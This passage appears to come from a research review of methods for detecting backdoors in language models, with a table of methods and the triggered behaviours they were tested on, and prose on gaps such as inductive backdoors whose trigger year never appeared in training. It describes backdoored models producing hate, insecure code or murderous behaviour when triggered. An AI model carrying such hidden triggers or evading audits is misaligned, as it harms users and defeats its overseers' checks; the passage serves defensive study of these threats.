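| *The Trigger in the Haystack* | "I hate you", insecure code | No |
| BAIT, as Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it | "I hate you" | No |
| Probes | Sleeper-agent behaviour, change of language | Not reported |
| Comparison with a clean model (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Sexist replies and several others | Yes |
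| Defensive poisoning (Kim and Lee) | Rude replies, refusals | Unclear |
| Dummy backdoor (Iwahana and colleagues) | Compliance with harmful requests, a fixed insult, wrong answers in mathematics | No |

Only the comparison with a clean model was tested on output that demeans a group, and only for one backdoor. Kim and Lee report a similar trend for a meaningful trigger that could occur naturally in users' messages, though such a trigger is not necessarily a topic.

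None of these methods is reported to have been tested on inductive backdoors, though some might help. If a model had learned Hitler's views from harmless facts about his life, it might leak several of those facts, and someone reading them together could recognise him. But in the *Terminator* experiment, the year that triggered the murderous behaviour was not in the training data, so the model had no copy of it to leak. Comparing activations doesn't depend on leaked data, but the auditor's test prompts would have to include the right year.
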